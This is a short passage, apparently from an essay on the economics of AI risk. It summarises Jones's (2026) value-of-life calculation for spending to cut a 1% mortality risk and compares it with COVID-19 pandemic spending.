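A simpler calculation avoids most of these choices. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a talk to Stanford alumni, Jones (2026) starts from the $10 million that American policymakers typically assign to preventing one death. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's output per person. If the risk is spread over two decades, that would justify spending about 5% of output each year, provided the money removed the risk. The United States gave up about 4% of its output during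 the COVID-19 pandemic to reduce a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Jones's calculation counts only people already alive, so even someone who thinks never being born harms nobody has reason to accept it.
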